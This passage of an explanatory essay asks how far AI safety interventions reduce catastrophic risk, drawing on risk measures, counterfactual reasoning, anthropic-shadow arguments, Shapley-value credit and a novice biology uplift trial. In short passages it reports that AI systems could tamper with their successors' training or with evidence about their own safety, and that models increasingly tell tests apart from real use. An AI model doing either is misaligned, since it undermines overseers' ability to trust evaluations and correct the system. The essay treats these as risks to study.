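# Can Anyone Measure How Much a Safety Intervention Reduced Catastrophic AI Risk?

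## What it means to say that an intervention reduced the risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause harm on a very large scale, or help someone to cause it. An intervention is a deliberate act meant to make such harm less likely. For example, governments pass laws that require developers to look for dangers, philanthropic donors fund research on why AI systems behave as they do, and AI companies test new models before release, build safeguards that block dangerous requests or delay a model. An intervention reduced the risk if the probability of a catastrophe is lower with it than it would have been without it. We can't get either probability from historical records, because only one of the two cases ever happens and such catastrophes are rare or unprecedented.

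Governments have to decide on safety measures while the evidence is still uncertain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes this as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave their societies exposed.

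### What counts as a catastrophe

Lawmakers and companies define catastrophic risk very differently. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), which regulates developers of the largest models, sets a fairly low threshold. It defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing these risks. The first version of the policy, in 2023, referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

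In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) objected that such thresholds lacked a rigorous justification and that a developer could argue for a higher one to put its own system in a lower risk class. The 2023 text also counted only devastation that a model "directly caused", which excludes, for example, an AI arms race that ends in war.

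How much an intervention reduces catastrophic risk depends on the threshold for calling an event a catastrophe. A filter that denies amateurs help with a crude chemical attack might noticeably lower the chance of an incident with 50 casualties but barely change the chance of human extinction. A broad definition is the most useful for comparing interventions. It covers any event, caused or materially aided by AI, that kills very large numbers of people or does lasting damage to the institutions societies depend on. Anyone who gives a probability for such an event should also give the threshold.

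Such an event could happen in two main ways, through misuse or through loss of control. In misuse, people use AI to do harm, for instance to make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Anthropic is particularly worried that systems with wide access inside an AI company could tamper with the training of their successors, or with the evidence about their own safety, making a later catastrophe much more likely.

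Many interventions address only one route to catastrophe, so they reduce total risk by a smaller proportion than they reduce the risk from that route. Suppose the total risk is 10%, and misuse accounts for 3 percentage points of it. A safeguard that removes a tenth of the misuse risk lowers the total to 9.7%, a relative reduction of 3%.

### Absolute and relative reduction

Medicine has standard measures for this kind of comparison. *Understanding and communicating epidemiological measures of risk and benefit* illustrates them with an imaginary trial in which 20 of 100 people on a placebo and 12 of 100 on the treatment develop a disease. The risk is 20% without treatment and 12% with it. The absolute risk reduction is the difference, 8 percentage points. Dividing that difference by the risk without treatment gives the relative risk reduction, 40%.

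For AI, write p₀ for the probability of a catastrophe over a stated period without the intervention and p₁ for the probability with it:

- absolute risk reduction = p₀ − p₁
- relative risk reduction = (p₀ − p₁) / p₀

If a law lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 10% to 9.5%, the absolute reduction is 0.5 percentage points and the relative reduction is 5%. People who work on catastrophic risk often give absolute reductions in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. The absolute reduction here is 50 basis points.

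Zaitoon, Abdul-Ghani and DeFronzo (2026), in *Relative risk reduction is not enough*, point out that similar relative effects in heart and kidney trials produce quite different absolute benefits, depending on the patients' underlying risk and the length of follow-up. Estimates of underlying AI risk vary enough to outweigh the other influences on absolute benefit. Two experts may agree that a law removes 5% of the risk, but if one puts the risk without the law at 2% and the other at 40%, the absolute reduction is 10 basis points by the first estimate and 200 by the second. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a reporting guideline, recommends giving both relative and absolute effects, because relative effects tend to be more stable across groups with different underlying risk but on their own can make an effect on a rare outcome look larger than it is.

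A claim of reduced risk also needs to state the period it covers. A risk of 1% a year comes to about 9.6% over ten years. Halving the annual risk lowers that total by about 46 basis points if the effect lasts one year, and by about 467 if it lasts all ten. *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism*, an essay on what donors concerned with the far future should pay for, similarly treats a basis point off the cumulative risk to humanity's survival as a much greater achievement than a basis point off the risk per century. The choice of period is especially important for delays. If a pause merely moves a catastrophe from 2029 to 2031, it reduces the risk through 2030 but not the risk through 2040.

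The hard part is p₀, the probability of the catastrophe in the counterfactual where the intervention never happened. Frontier Economics notes in *Counterfactuals for Research and Innovation Evaluation* (2024), a study for the UK's research funding agency, that nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators have to estimate it. p₀ is easy to confuse with the risk before the intervention. Because AI capabilities grow quickly, the risk might rise from 4% to 7% in the years after a law takes effect, when it would have reached 9% without the law. A before-and-after comparison would then show a 3-point increase, although the law reduced the risk by 2 points.

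Someone assessing a safeguard usually wants to know what the same model would have done without it, not what would have happened in a world without AI. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) does use the outcome with no AI agent deployed as one of its two reference values, which suits a paper about whether an agent undoes benefits that human activity has already secured. Company documents can also use terms that are easily mistaken for absolute risk reduction. Anthropic uses "absolute risk" to mean the risk left after its mitigations, and its "marginal" analysis weighs the risk from its own systems against the risk that other developers' systems pose anyway.

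### Forecasts, side effects and degrees of belief

Forecasting what an intervention will do is different from estimating what it did. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its central guidance on evaluation, tells officials to ask beforehand how a measure should work and whether its assumptions hold, and afterwards whether it worked, by how much and at what cost. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) makes forecasts. It builds on a procedure in which a language model writes scenarios of harm and rewrites each one as if a proposed policy were in force. Lay people then rate both versions from 1 to 5 for severity, number of people affected and plausibility. The result is a weighted change in the first two ratings, which may help officials rank proposals. The method uses plausibility only to screen out poor scenarios, so it does not estimate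 how much less likely the harm becomes.

A forecast and a later assessment can differ widely even if nobody made a mistake. Suppose a government funds a defence against one kind of AI-assisted attack and expects it to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 20 basis points. Researchers later establish that the models of the time could not have helped the attackers. The assessed reduction is then close to zero, though funding the defence may have been a good decision given the evidence available. The absence of a catastrophe is little evidence of whether the defence reduced the risk, since there may well have been none without it.

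A second distinction lies between gross and net effects. HCA's *Additionality Guide* (2014), written for appraising public projects in Britain, asks for the net change over what would happen anyway, with negative impacts counted alongside positive ones. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* likewise uses "net" for a treatment's benefit minus the harm it does. (Some evaluators use "gross" differently, for the whole observed outcome before they work out how much of it the intervention caused, as in the Social Research Association's *Advanced evaluation glossary of selected terms*.)

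An AI safety intervention could affect competitors enough to increase overall risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The 2026 version makes delay depend partly on what other developers do. Anthropic reasons that if one company paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. To use invented numbers, a pause that cuts the risk from one company's models by 40 basis points but adds 55 to the risk from its rivals' models has a gross benefit of 40 but increases net risk by 15. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument and concedes that the situation has not yet arisen. It is still right to count the effect on rivals, and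 the same applies to anyone who claims credit for a pause.

Finally, a 10% risk can be a frequency or a degree of belief. In medicine it is usually a frequency. *A review of risk concepts and models*, which is about predicting strokes, calculates absolute risk as the number of events in a group divided by the number of people in it. Nobody can calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe this way, because there is no group of comparable civilisations in which to count catastrophes. A 10% risk of AI catastrophe expresses a degree of belief, meaning how strongly someone expects one given what they know. So p₀ and p₁ should come from the same person with the same information. If one forecaster gives 12% without a treaty and another gives 8% with it, the 4-point gap may reflect only their different temperaments.

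### From activity to lower probability

Few interventions affect the probability of a catastrophe directly. The UK government's guidance recommends writing out a "Theory of Change", a chain from inputs through outputs and outcomes to the final impact, with the assumption behind each link. It also suggests listing why each step might fail. In the chain for AI risk, an activity produces an output, the output changes how models or organisations behave, and that change removes or weakens paths to disaster, which lowers its probability.

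| Intervention | Output | Behaviour that has to change | Path it might weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Published safety plans, incident reports | Developers find and fix dangers they would have left alone | Release of a dangerous model without protection |
| Research result | A method for detecting deception by a model | Developers adopt it and respond to what they find | Sabotage that nobody notices |
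| Evaluation | A test result | Someone delays, restricts or protects the model | Weapons help for novices |
| Safeguard | A working filter or access control | The system stops answering dangerous requests | Weapons help for novices |

A safeguard affects risk most directly, because installing it changes what a system does. But it reduces the risk of disaster only if would-be attackers cannot get the same help from another model. A research result affects risk less directly, since a developer must know of it, be able to use it and have a reason to accept the drawbacks of using it. The effect of a law depends on the conduct of the people it regulates. California's act requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and the State of California noted in its findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

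An evaluation differs from other interventions because it changes what people know about a model without changing the model itself. Suppose a forecaster estimates a 1% chance that a new model leads to a catastrophe. A good test result would lower the estimate to 0.6%, a bad one would raise it to 1.4%, and the two are equally likely. The average is still 1%, as it must be if the forecaster is consistent, so the test alone does not reduce the risk on average. If the developer responds to a bad result by adding protections that lower the risk from 1.4% to 0.9%, the average falls to 0.75%, and the test and response together reduce the risk by 0.25 percentage points. If the developer also drops some precautions after a good result, raising the risk from 0.6% to 0.8%, the reduction is only 0.15 percentage points.

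Developers sometimes act on test results. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a reassuring test result less trustworthy.

Monitoring after release also reduces risk only if someone acts on it. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems in operation, multiplies the probabilities that someone detects a failure, that they then intervene in time, and that the intervention contains the damage. With 90% detection, a 10% chance of a timely response and 90% containment, monitoring stops about 8% of failures. Raising detection to 99% increases that to about 9%, while raising the chance of a timely response to 50% instead increases it to about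 40%. *R-BED* also warns that monitoring can lower the expected loss and still fail when many failures arrive at once and exhaust the capacity to respond, which bears directly on catastrophic risk.

An analyst can be very unsure of the total risk and still know something about the difference an intervention makes. Two monitoring policies for the same system share most of their uncertainty, such as how often failures occur and how much damage they do. In a hypothetical case from the framework, giving these shared factors the same values under both policies puts the avoided loss between 252 and 6,912 units. Bounding each policy's loss separately and then subtracting gives a range from −7,976 to 11,576, which includes negative values and so does not establish that monitoring helps.

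Later links in the chain are harder to observe. Anyone can count grants, papers and published safety plans. Experiments can measure changes in a model's behaviour, at least under test conditions. Changes inside organisations are only partly visible. Under the California act, for example, developers' incident reports and their assessments of risk from internal use go to a state agency and are exempt from public-records requests. Judging whether a path to disaster has become weaker takes further inference. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a score on a benchmark, a standard test of what models can do, is evidence about capability, and that an assessor must still connect that capability to a particular deployment, a mechanism of harm and its consequences. Kasirzadeh calls the probability of catastrophe itself an unobservable variable, which companies infer from indicators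 such as test results.

The UK government considers control-group methods less feasible for evaluating a policy when the expected effect is small or many steps removed from the policy, or when the policy launches nationwide all at once. Most AI safety measures meet at least one of these conditions. In such cases, the government recommends testing each link in the causal chain and ruling out other explanations, which typically doesn't produce a single number for the impact. An evaluator who did this could show that a law changed how developers behave, but would still need a model or someone's judgement to estimate the resulting reduction in risk in basis points.

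## Why years without a catastrophe prove little, and how credit can be divided

If a government passes a law against some danger from AI, each year without a catastrophe is only very weak evidence that the law works. Waiting would be the simplest way to judge an intervention, but nobody now alive would see enough of those years to learn much.

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a law halves this to 0.5% if it works and changes nothing if it doesn't. A quiet year then has a probability of 99.5% if the law works and 99% if it doesn't. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 1.005, which is how strongly a single quiet year favours "it worked" over "it did not". If the years are independent, these ratios multiply, so n quiet years favour "it worked" by a factor of

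(0.995 / 0.99)ⁿ ≈ exp(0.005n)

Ten quiet years give a factor of 1.05. Someone who began by thinking the law as likely to work as not should then be 51% confident that it did, and after a century 62% confident. A factor of 20, which would bring the same person to about 95%, takes roughly 600 years. The wait depends on how large the risk is and how much of it the intervention removes:

| Annual risk without the intervention | Annual risk with it | Quiet years needed for a factor of 20 |
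|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | about 300 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 600 |
| 1% | 0.95% | about 5,900 |
| 10% | 5% | about 55 |

Years without a catastrophe provide evidence faster when the risk is high, but a long run of them is then unlikely. If the intervention works but still leaves a 5% risk every year, the world has only a 6% chance of getting through 55 years without a catastrophe. Nor would a catastrophe prove that an intervention had failed. In the first example, a catastrophe is twice as likely in any given year if the law failed, so it would lower someone's confidence in the law from 50% to 33%.

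The calculation also assumes that p₀, the risk without the law, is known to be 1%, but nobody knows p₀. Suppose one analyst believes that the law halved a 1% risk, while another believes that the risk was already 0.5% and the law did nothing. Both expect a quiet year with a probability of 99.5%, so no number of quiet years after the law can be evidence for one view over the other. This is roughly why people could still disagree about the Year 2000 computer problem after it passed quietly.

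Drug researchers avoid the long wait by following many people at once. Six hundred patients followed for a year provide 600 patient-years of evidence, and a control group shows what happens without the drug. Researchers studying AI catastrophes have only one world to observe and no control group.

The risk may also change as AI does. Suppose it starts at 0.1% a year and doubles annually as models become more capable. Over the first five years it adds up to about 3.1%, slightly less than the risk in the sixth year alone. If a safeguard halves the risk throughout, five years without a catastrophe are only 1.016 times as likely with the safeguard as without it. The safeguard might also stop working once models are strong enough to get round it, and nobody could tell this in advance from a good record with weaker models. Engineers who face rare disasters often study precursors instead, because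 partial failures happen more often than complete ones.

### The rule of three

Medical researchers have a shortcut for estimating an upper limit on the risk of an event that hasn't happened yet. If the event doesn't occur in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance that it never occurs in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, if 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has a seizure, the upper bound on the risk of a seizure is about 1 in 1,000.

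*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. It also warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for harms, how many patients they followed, and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule's role in drug regulation and notes that, because the bound depends only on the sample size, it can suggest that an event nobody has seen is more frequent than it really is.

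AI has only a four-year record without a catastrophe, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The shortcut isn't accurate for so few years, but solving the equation exactly gives an upper bound on the risk of 53% a year. Hardly anyone believes the risk has been that high, but the record alone can't exclude it at the usual level of confidence. Lowering the bound to 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

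Turning an upper bound into an estimate requires an assumption about how likely a catastrophe could plausibly have been to begin with. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After n years without a catastrophe, it gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of one in the next year, or 17% after four years. Nearly all of that 17% comes from the starting assumption, and a forecaster who started with a different one could get 0.1% from the same four years.

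Comparing the bounds from two periods doesn't reveal the effect of an intervention. If there were no catastrophes in the forty years before a law or the forty years after it, the upper bound on the risk would be about 7.5% a year in both periods, and the law could have halved the risk, doubled it or left it unchanged.

The advice to check how thoroughly anyone looked also applies to AI. Everyone would notice a pandemic, but they might miss its link to an AI model. The start of a loss of control might be harder to see. If an AI system tampered with the training of its successor, which Anthropic fears could happen, everyone might still record the year as uneventful.

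### Catastrophes that leave no survivors

Some philosophers and scientists have argued that years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence than these calculations suggest. If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the years, so anyone who looks at the record will find that humanity survived. For this reason, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that life's survival for nearly 4 billion years doesn't by itself show that events that would destroy the Earth are rare.

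Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, estimated how large the resulting error could be. In their model a huge volcanic eruption happens in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives an eruption with probability Q. Among the observers who exist afterwards, the share with an eruption in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues took the probability of an eruption, P, as 0.5 and the probability of surviving one, Q, as 0.1. Of 1,000 inhabited planets, 500 have an eruption, and the inhabitants survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, only 50 of which have had an eruption. The survivors therefore see a frequency of 1 in 11, while the true probability is 1 in 2, or 5.5 times higher. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. The researchers concluded that the historical record deserves "no confidence" as a guide to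 the probability of events that nobody could survive.

Physicists had argued that particle colliders were safe because the Earth and the Moon had survived more energetic collisions with cosmic rays for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues rejected this well-known argument, saying that the record should not reassure us because nobody could have observed a different one.

The paper is mainly about natural hazards. It lists AI among the human-made ones and says that deep history usually provides little evidence about them. But if the paper's reasoning is correct, it also applies to the years since an AI safety law took effect. Years without a catastrophe would then be no evidence about whether the law had reduced the risk of extinction, and even the factor of 1.05 after a decade would disappear.

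In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the effect makes no difference to the estimate. Survival is itself evidence that potentially fatal eruptions are rare, but survivors' records also tend to contain fewer eruptions than the underlying probability would suggest. These two considerations cancel out, so the observed frequency is a reasonable guide to the true one when the record is long enough.

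The algebra is short. Suppose there have been k eruptions in n periods and none was fatal. If the probability of an eruption is p and the chance of surviving each one is q, the probability of this record is proportional to

pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

The last term is the same whatever p is, so it doesn't affect which values of p the record favours. One eruption in 11 periods favours a probability of 1 in 11 over a probability of 1 in 2 by about 72 to 1, whether eruptions are usually fatal or usually harmless. The figure of 5.5 is correct for someone who already knows that the probability is 1 in 2 and that people survived, and who should therefore expect to find eruptions in about 1 period in 11. That doesn't mean someone who finds 1 in 11 should infer 1 in 2. Thomas regards that inference as base-rate neglect, because it ignores what survival had already shown.

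Thomas argues that people can treat their own survival as evidence of low risk, even though they couldn't have observed anything else. In Thomas's example, Jack lives on Earth and Jill studies it from Mars, where she faces no danger. Jill could have watched the Earth's inhabitants die out, so when she learns that they didn't, she should clearly conclude that fatal eruptions are probably rare. Jack knows the same history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see why that should change their estimates of how often fatal eruptions occur.

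Crisford, in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had earlier reached a similar conclusion with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player who survives the first shot must take a second and may switch guns. Someone who thinks survival is uninformative should be indifferent about switching, but a policy of keeping the same gun gives about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while a policy of switching gives about 1 in 1,000. This is a strong reason to treat survival as evidence when making decisions, whatever one thinks about the philosophy.

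The dispute isn't quite over, and it partly depends on the "reference class", the set of observers from which a person should consider themselves randomly drawn. Crisford found that the shadow returns if there are many inhabited planets and the class contains only observers at the same point in their planet's history. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose, 2024) opened an online discussion of Thomas's paper, in which Lukas Finnveden tried an example with two planets and a more ordinary reference class. At the outset, the risk per period was equally likely to be 50% or 10%. When someone finds that their planet has survived the first period, ordinary reasoning lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 35.7%. Finnveden's version lowered it to 38.5%, while a full shadow would have left it at 50%.

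In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) approach the question from astrobiology. They treat one's own existence as evidence, multiplying the probability that a person with one's exact memories exists by the probability of being that person among everyone in the reference class. They argue, so far without a formal theory, that the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions if the class is large enough. By that standard, an anthropic shadow that appears only with a very narrow class looks weak.

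Thomas has the stronger argument, and it makes our long survival useful evidence about natural risks. In one calculation that Thomas defends, 200,000 years of human existence favour an annual extinction risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one. AI has no comparable record. Even if every year without a catastrophe counts fully as evidence, a single decade or century of them still proves little, as the earlier calculations showed. Thomas notes that there is little evidence about new kinds of catastrophe caused by new technology, and Crisford considers only risks that have stayed fairly steady.

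For many AI catastrophes the dispute hardly matters, because an attack that killed millions of people, for example, would leave billions to record it. If an event had a probability of 1 in 2 and humanity had a 99% chance of surviving it, then under the 2010 model survivors would underestimate the event's probability by a factor of only 1.005.

### Dividing credit between interventions

Even if someone established how far the risk had fallen, it would be unclear how much of the fall to credit to companies, governments or donors, because they all act at the same time. An evaluator might work out how much the risk would rise if one intervention were removed and the others stayed in place. That rise is the intervention's counterfactual credit. This method works well for one intervention at a time, but the credits often don't add up to the total fall in risk.

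Interventions can be substitutes, meaning they do much the same job. A developer might install a filter that refuses dangerous questions about pathogens and a monitor that suspends the accounts of people who ask them. Suppose the risk is 10% with neither safeguard, 2% with either one and 1% with both. Taking away either one raises the risk from 1% to 2%, so each gets credit for 1 percentage point, although together they lower the risk by 9 points.

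Other interventions are complements and achieve little separately. An evaluation that finds dangerous capabilities may change nothing unless a law makes the developer act on the result, and the law may be useless without the evaluation. Suppose the two together reduce the risk from 10% to 4%, while either alone leaves it at 10%. Removing either one would undo the whole reduction, so each gets credit for 6 percentage points, and the credits add up to twice the actual reduction.

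Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when each of several causes would have been enough alone to produce it. If the filter alone or the monitor alone would cut the risk from 10% to 2%, and having both brought no further gain, neither would get any counterfactual credit for the 8-point fall. Partial overdetermination is hard to avoid. Even two safeguards that fail independently, each stopping 80% of the danger, would reduce the risk from 10% to 2% and then to 0.4%, so the one added first would remove 8 points and the second only 1.6.

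The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages over these orders of arrival. Write v(S) for the risk reduction that a set of interventions S achieves without any others. With n interventions in total, the credit for intervention i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of interventions in S and the sum runs over every set that leaves out i, including the empty one. The factorials give the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With two interventions there are only two orders. The filter removes 8 points if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, an average of 4.5. The evaluation removes nothing if it comes first and 6 points if it comes second, an average of 3.

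| | Filter and monitor | Evaluation and law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither | 10% | 10% |
| Risk with only one | 2% | 10% |
| Risk with both | 1% | 4% |
| Total reduction | 9 points | 6 points |
| Counterfactual credit | 1 point each | 6 points each |
| Shapley value | 4.5 points each | 3 points each |

Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* for using Shapley values instead of counterfactual credit. Shapley values always sum to the total effect. Contributors who play the same role get equal credit, one who never makes a difference gets none, and nobody can gain by waiting to arrive last. The Shapley value is the only rule that has these properties and also makes the credits for separate steps add up.

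Several of Sempere's examples are about shared responsibility. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus at about the same time, so on the counterfactual view neither deserves any credit, while Shapley values give them half each. The same applies to harm. Suppose ten people each replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it, and the first release does all the damage. Each of the ten can say the damage would have happened anyway, but Shapley values assign each a tenth of it.

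Shapley values also keep donors from counting the same benefit more than once. Suppose saving one life takes four parties, and each spends $5,000. All four can truthfully report that the life would have been lost without them and that they saved it for $5,000, though the total cost was $20,000. Shapley values would credit each party with a quarter of a life. A donor who instead adds up the four reports across a portfolio will count the same life four times, and a donor who adds up claimed reductions in AI risk could make the same mistake.

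### Why a decision needs the marginal effect

Sempere also makes the stronger claim that people should choose their actions by Shapley value. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit, or each fund a separate project that costs $1,000 and produces 10. If both back the joint project, each gets counterfactual credit for all 15 units, because the project would fail if either withdrew. Each would get credit for only 10 by funding a small project. Donors who seek the most counterfactual credit may therefore settle on the joint project and produce 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the small ones, which favours the better outcome.

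But this depends on both donors still being free to choose. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 into the joint project and can't get it back. Alice's money will now produce 15 units if she joins him and 10 if she doesn't, so she should join him. If she followed the Shapley values, she would fund the small project, and the total would fall from 15 to 10. She needs to know the marginal effect of her money, which is the difference between the outcomes of her available choices given what Bob has done.

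The same goes for the two safeguards. Suppose a developer already has the filter and can add only one more measure, either the monitor or better protection against a separate danger. The added protection would remove 2 points whatever else is in place, so its Shapley value is 2. The monitor's Shapley value is higher, at 4.5 points, but with the filter already in place the monitor would remove only 1 point, so the developer should choose the added protection.

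Marginal effects can mislead people who act separately. If one team at the company drops the filter because removing it alone adds only 1 point of risk, and another team drops the monitor for the same reason, the risk goes from 1% back to 10%. A manager who could stop both teams should compare the outcomes of the whole decision, which are a 10% risk without both safeguards and a 1% risk with them.

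Often the other parties haven't decided yet, so the marginal effect depends on a forecast of what they will do. Suppose a donor is considering paying for the evaluation and believes the law has a 30% chance of passing whether or not the evaluation exists. The expected reduction from the evaluation is 30% of 6 points, or 1.8 points. The Shapley value of 3 points would overstate this, and the counterfactual credit of 6 points applies only if the law is certain to pass.

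Shapley values are better suited to dividing credit afterwards, for example when a funder pays for past impact. Even then, the shares depend on how one groups the contributors. Sempere gives an invented example in which an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations at $0.40 each. If the same government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000 at $2.20 each. In the AI example, splitting the evaluation between a team that designs the tests and a team that runs them would raise the evaluators' combined share from 3 points to 4 and cut the law's share to 2.

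Shapley values can also give a participant credit for what it would have done. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $1 million on bednets. A government department would otherwise have spent $500,000 on them and had no other use for the money. The department gets a quarter of the credit even though it spends nothing. That may be a reasonable way to recognise a willing partner, but anyone who paid according to these shares would be paying the department for bednets it never bought.

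The method needs more counterfactuals than the one it replaces. To divide credit between two interventions, an evaluator needs the risk with neither, with each one separately and with both. Only one of those four probabilities describes the actual world, and a few years without a catastrophe can't establish even that one. Ten interventions require 1,024 probabilities, and twenty require more than a million. Sempere acknowledges that large cases need approximations, but sampling only some of the combinations saves computing time and doesn't show what the risk would have been in each. Someone deciding whether to add one more safeguard needs only two of these probabilities, the risk with it and the risk without it, given everything else in place.

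## Controlled experiments on people and AI models

Experiments can compare outcomes with and without a safeguard, which history doesn't allow, provided they measure something much more common than a catastrophe. Under each condition, researchers can count how many people complete a laboratory task with an AI model's help, or how often a model breaks its instructions. These are intermediate outcomes, early steps in the causal chain that leads to a lower risk.

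Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can be badly misleading. Suppose AI makes no difference to a task at which skilled people succeed 20% of the time and unskilled people 5%. If 80% of the AI users are skilled but only 20% of the others are, the users will succeed 17% of the time and the others 8%. Randomly assigning who gets the AI removes this problem, because the two groups then have the same skill and motivation on average, as well as the same traits that nobody thought to measure. The control group shows what would have happened without the AI, so the difference between the groups estimates the AI's average effect. Chance can still make the groups differ, but statisticians can calculate how large such differences are likely to be, and they shrink as the groups grow. Even with randomisation, the result may not hold for other people, harder tasks or newer models.

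### Novices in a laboratory

Uplift is how much access to an AI model improves a person's performance. It matters for catastrophic risk because a model that turns amateurs into competent virologists would greatly increase the number of people able to make a biological weapon. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested for uplift with a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, call it the largest and longest trial of its kind.

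The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled a demanding virology procedure, and received no training except in safety. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of the three core tasks as their main outcome.

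| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | Ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | p = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | p = 0.025 |

On the main outcome, the group with models did slightly worse, but the interval is wide enough to include both a three-quarters cut in the success rate and a 2.6-fold increase. The trial was too small for such a hard procedure. Its designers had assumed that about 19% of the internet group would finish, and forecasters had also expected far more successes than there were. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect.

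Other results suggest that the models helped a little. Participants with models got further on average, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, which gave a success rate 1.42 times as high with AI on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after the main result turned out uninformative, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. The figures for regular attenders leave out 13 people from one group and 12 from the other. Dropping people after randomisation can reintroduce bias, though the nearly equal numbers make that less of a worry here.

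Participants who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. This doesn't show that the models were useless, because participants chose how much to use them, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help. Only the comparison between the two groups avoids this problem, because participants were randomly assigned to a group.

The trial also provides little evidence about AI in late 2026. It used models from mid-2025, and participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

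Models have helped novices more on computer-based tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without models on written questions and coding problems in biology, and found that accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them. The study describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about three and a half times as high. On one virology test, the average score was 0.051 without models and 0.277 with them. An assessor who saw only these scores might expect a large effect in the laboratory, where Hong and colleagues found at most a modest one. Part of the gap may exist because text conveys practical skill badly. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

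Developers often run exercises without a control group. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of one from Anthropic's system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Thirteen of 16 participants in a biology exercise said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. These figures are opinions about what would have happened without the model, which nobody tested. Such opinions can be unreliable. Among Active Site's participants, those without models became more convinced between the second week and the eighth that models would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that the models had helped.

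### A third group to measure the safeguard

Active Site measured the effect of access to a model, which is a different quantity from the effect of a safeguard. Measuring the safeguard would take a third group, whose members use the same model with its protections switched on. Write I for the success rate with the internet only, U for the rate with an unprotected model and S for the rate with a protected one:

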